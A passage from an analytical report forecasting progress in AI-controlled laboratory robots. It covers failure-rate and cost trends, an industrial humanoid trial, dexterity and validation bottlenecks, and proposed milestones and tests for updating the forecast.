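| 1 in 16,000 (the Liverpool robot) | 13 | 23 months | 13 years |

The failure rate may not keep halving at a steady pace, because the causes of failure change as models improve. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in 59% and 64% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones. When the stronger models score low, the cause is usually a mistake that extra actions can't repair.

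### Speed and cost

The best speed rose from 12.4 to 54.4 subtasks per hour in 57 days, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask in 55 days. Leet and colleagues estimate that speed doubles every 45.4 days and cost halves every 23.2 days, but they call these figures exploratory because the speed fit uses only four record-setters and the cost fit only three. The speed estimate is sensitive to the intermediate records, since the first and last alone would imply a doubling every 27 days.

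Extrapolating either trend for a year gives absurd results. The robot would complete four subtasks a second, which is faster than the arm could plausibly move, and each subtask would cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The model can keep getting faster, but once it is fast enough, the arm's movements will limit the pace.

The best score, speed and price also belong to different models, so a laboratory can't yet buy all three together. GPT-6 Astra on its fastest service was the quickest, completing a subtask every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the cheapest, at $0.38 per subtask, and took about 4.2 minutes. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score but was the slowest, at about 8.5 minutes per subtask.

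### Reasons to expect fast progress

All the models in the comparison used the same type of robot and the same commands, so the improvement came from the models. Nobody had to record demonstrations for it. If this continues, a laboratory's robot could become more capable whenever a developer releases a better model. Agents that write code can also adapt to a bench on site, as WetRobo's did in two laboratories.

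Training data and simulators are growing too. Abuelsamen reports that research on learned control of robot hands roughly tripled between 2022 and 2024, and that most of the 2025 papers use methods that learn from human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues found that rendering 339 frames from two cameras took 15.6 seconds in *DexBioLab* and 1,092 seconds with *AutoBio*'s renderer. Faster rendering shortens training, but it does not add physics that the simulator lacks.

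Robots can already do contact-rich work in some factories. According to Rivière and Denain, the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Connecting laboratory tubing poses a similar problem.

### What the Mercedes-Benz trial controlled

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls its most capable vision-language-action model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its assigned container. The success rate was 96%. Another model tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and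 hands.

This is strong evidence that a learned policy can do useful work outside a research laboratory. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance improved markedly after a few more weeks of training and dropped only slightly on the real line. But the parts were rigid, each had an assigned container, and the robot repeated one kind of operation. A dropped bracket may also still be usable, unlike a spilled sample. The developers did not disclose the number of trials, the duration or the pace of the line. If the 96% applied to each part, a robot equally reliable at racking tubes would fill a 24-place rack without error only 38% of the time.

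Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other real tasks, including pipetting. 凤凰网科技 reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. If these are relative increases, a 100% rise could mean going from 20% to 40%, so we can't tell from these figures how reliably the robot pipettes.

### Reasons to expect slow progress

Robots are still worse at precise manipulation than at picking and placing. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's figures for an earlier version of the model. A humanoid with multi-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 40% at a task with a ziplock bag, and 36% at screwing in a bulb. Capping a tube is similar to screwing in a bulb, because both require the robot to start the thread straight.

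A laboratory can adopt a new language model in a day, but the model won't give a robot a sense of touch, and new hands take longer to design, install and calibrate. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, note that many laboratory robots have no touch sensors and depend entirely on vision. They also describe robots that used touch and force sensing to align a well plate to within a millimetre, so the technology exists, but laboratories have to buy, fit and maintain it. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) explains that one gripper often can't switch reliably between different kinds of laboratory object without a mechanical change, and presents a two-armed robot with interchangeable adapters.

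Physical work also wears out equipment and has effects that nobody can undo. Zhu and Cai conclude that robotics and automated laboratories have so far proved feasible within limits, but have not shown that they can work reliably unattended in open settings. Published tests measure wear much less often than success, so the effect of wear on the pace of progress is uncertain.

Validation may become the slowest step. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a laboratory needs 299 successes in a row. With one robot, that takes about 100 hours for a 20-minute task and about ten months for an overnight protocol. Several new models might be released in those ten months, and the laboratory would have to decide whether its earlier trials still counted. Rapid improvement could therefore leave laboratories with robots that are probably reliable but that they haven't had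 time to validate.

### Earlier forecasts and the pace of adoption

In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of about 2022 for when AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reported that the fastest system folded napkins at about 60% of human speed, while others took about five times as long as a person to fold towels. The forecast was therefore at least four years too early, but one miss isn't enough to judge whether robotics forecasts are generally too optimistic.

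Pessimistic assessments can also become outdated. The same Epoch AI review found that robots rarely showed they could transfer a skill to new objects or settings without retraining. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra assembled parts with no training on the robot or the task.

Adopting a technology usually takes longer than demonstrating it. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia recount that laboratory robots of the 1980s and 1990s could already transfer samples, dose reagents and, in some cases, sense whether they had gripped something. Few laboratories bought them, because they were expensive and hard to adapt to new procedures. Incompatible software kept later systems isolated from each other. Even where robots work well, the market grows more slowly than benchmark scores improve. Rivière and Denain put the growth of the warehouse robotics market at 15 to 20% a year, or doubling every four to five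 years. A forecast of how many laboratories will use capable robots should allow for this slower pace.

### Milestones on the ADePT scale

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia's ADePT framework rates laboratory robots on four dimensions. Adaptability and learning covers how well a robot adjusts to new tasks and conditions. Dexterity depends on its joints, grippers and force control. Perception covers what it can sense and whether it uses that information while working. Task complexity covers long procedures with decisions along the way.

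The scale helps because different systems are strongest on different dimensions. Some teams of robots complete long procedures, such as a 12-step workflow for X-ray analysis of powders, but most laboratory robots follow scripts and adapt little. Language models adapt more easily but are still clumsy. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Milestone | Adaptability and learning | Dexterity | Perception | Task complexity |
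|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable skill | Works with one type of tube | Caps 299 tubes in a row | Detects a loose cap | One operation |
| Unattended protocol | Recovers from common faults alone | Handles every vessel and tip in the protocol | Checks the result of each step | 20 steps, with nine in ten runs succeeding |
| Unmodified laboratory | Starts work in a second laboratory within a day | Handles unfamiliar caps, films and tubing | Finds clear vessels without markers | Switches between protocols on request |

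Machines that avoid hand-like action can reach the first two milestones early, as the capping machine and the Liverpool robot did. Reaching the third would come much closer to closing the manipulation gap. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) sets a similar standard for factories. A robot should handle several types of task, including unseen variations, without retraining, and should stop or ask for approval if its solution strays too far from its instructions.

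### Observations that would change the estimate

Repeating Leet and colleagues' tests with newer models would be a quick check on the trend. Scores well above 48% would be evidence of continued fast progress, especially if complete successes rose along with partial credit. If scores levelled off because of irreversible errors, it would suggest a longer timeline.

A better test would track the failure rate of a laboratory skill that robots now complete half the time. After six months, the rate would be about 5% if failures halved every 54 days, and about 35% if they halved once a year. Running 20 trials at that point would usually distinguish the two, because the chance of three or fewer failures would be 99% at the faster pace and 4% at the slower one. The test should use real liquid and count a spill or contaminated tip as a failure.

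Evidence from a second laboratory would matter even more. The estimate should move earlier if a robot started work there within a day, using ordinary equipment and no new fixtures, and if several unrelated laboratories repeated the result. It should move later if the newest models still needed custom handles, markers and hours of practice on each bench. A complete record of several months' work in an ordinary laboratory would justify a larger change than another high score on a household task, if it included the error rate of each step and the variation between runs, as Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia recommend.
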